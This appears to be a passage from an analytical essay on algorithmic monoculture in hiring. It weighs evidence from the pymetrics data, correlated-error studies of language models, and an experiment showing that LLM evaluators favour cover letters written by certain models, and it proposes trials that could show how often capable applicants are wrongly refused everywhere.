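Across all positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.839, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Testing by position therefore reveals group bias that pooling hides, but it does not show whether the same person was refused repeatedly. Official data cannot show that either, because employers report totals that nobody can link to an individual.

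Smith (2026) interviewed three of the researchers for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*. Kathleen Creel said it was the first time they could show the effect in real hiring data. Sarah Bana stressed that the paper contains no causal evidence.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of universal refusal matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of universal refusals in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening.

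This comparison is weaker than it looks. The experimenters designed their fictitious résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to refuse the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and human recruiters might well have refused the same ones repeatedly. The experimenters also generally did not send exactly the same résumé to several positions, so the reanalysis had to treat different résumés as one applicant if they shared a name and certain other details.

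### Whether the repeated refusals are deserved

Ten employers may refuse the same person because they all make the same mistake, or because each correctly sees that she can't do the job. *Picking on the Same Person* illustrates the second case with would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. The difference matters under Creel and Hellman's theory, which requires a justification for excluding someone from a whole field. A lack of ability may provide one.

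The shared-failure ratio cannot distinguish between the two explanations. For example, two employers might each refuse 200 of the same 1,000 applicants. In one market, 200 applicants are unqualified, and each employer independently refuses 70% of them and 7.5% of the others. In the other market, everyone is qualified, but both employers use a filter that rejects the 86 applicants with two-column résumés, and each independently refuses 12.5% of the rest.

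| | Employers recognise weak candidates | Employers share a layout fault |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer refuses | 200 | 200 |
| Both refuse | about 103 | about 100 |
| Shared-failure ratio | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Qualified people whom both refuse | about 5 | about 100 |

A researcher who saw only the refusals would find the two markets almost identical.

One possible solution is to allow statistically for the fact that some cases are harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried this with language models and multiple-choice questions, using a formula from educational testing:

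P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ measures how easy the question is, aᵢ measures how strongly ability affects the answer, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Earlier researchers, including those behind *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had not adjusted for difficulty. Once Jo and colleagues did so, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative. Models that had seemed to share mistakes were often just failing the same hard questions. Similarly, a weak applicant may be someone whom any competent employer would refuse.

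But this adjustment can also hide a shared fault, because it estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model rejects two-column résumés, the formula will treat the people who use them as difficult cases. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 40 random-forest models that predicted people's incomes. These seemed to have no excess agreement until the researchers added other types of model that disagreed with them. A complete monoculture is therefore the hardest kind to detect. Jo and colleagues also proved that some set of hidden characteristics can explain any pattern of agreement, so the decisions alone can't establish whether the models share a fault.

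### The evidence that could settle it

The missing quantity is the second term on the right:

share wrongly refused everywhere = (share refused everywhere) × (share of those people who would have done the job well)

For people who applied to four pymetrics positions, the first term, the share rejected from all four, is 10%. If 5% of those rejected would have done the job well, the software wrongly shut out 0.5% of the people who applied to four positions. If half would have done it well, that figure rises to 5%. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality or the models' validity, so their data are compatible with either figure.

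To find out, employers would have to hire some people the software refuses. In Smith's interview, Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the first stage and see how they fare. If several employers did this together for people all their systems had refused, about 400 hires would be enough to estimate the missing share to within five percentage points. Some would probably be bad hires, which helps explain why employers seldom volunteer. A trial task would be cheaper but would measure performance less directly.

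Such data would show which refusals were mistakes, but not why they happened. A good test sometimes refuses a capable person because relevant evidence was misleading, and a useless rule sometimes refuses someone who couldn't have done the job anyway. To show that a refusal was arbitrary, a researcher also needs a matched test, in which only an irrelevant detail changes.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, ran this kind of test on several evaluators. For ten jobs with 50 candidates each, eleven language models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, and nine of those models scored the applications. The evaluators tended to prefer letters from the same models, with an average rank correlation of 0.63 when they read only the letter. All nine disfavoured letters from the two small models that an applicant could run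 free on a laptop.

When the evaluators also saw the CV, this correlation fell to 0.27, and the most favoured author's advantage fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. A candidate may therefore be marked down for her letter by one evaluator but do better with another. Even so, in the worst pairing of authors, about 1.8 of every 25 well-matched candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of which model had written the letter. Pagan and colleagues used the similarity between CV and advertisement to judge how well candidates matched a job, so they too had no measure of actual performance, but they didn't need one to show that the preference for letters by certain models was irrelevant to merit.

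None of these studies has everything needed to find out how often employers' systems arbitrarily refuse the same capable people.

| Study | Real job applicants | Independent check on who deserved acceptance | Irrelevant feature changed, merit held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toups and colleagues | No | Yes, known answers and biopsies | No |
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | No, real résumés in simulated hiring | Partly, human ratings of 450 résumé–job pairs | No |
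| Bone and colleagues | No | No | Yes, signals of race, sex and age |
| Pagan and colleagues | No, real CVs in simulated hiring | No | Yes, the author of the letter |
| Bommasani and colleagues (pymetrics) | Yes | No | No |

The pymetrics records would be a good place to start, because they cover the same people across positions and the models produce the same results when rerun. A researcher could alter one game result at a time to see which refusals depended on it, and employers could supply performance ratings for a random sample of people they had hired despite a refusal. But Bommasani and colleagues had access to the data only until December 31, 2025, under their agreement with pymetrics.
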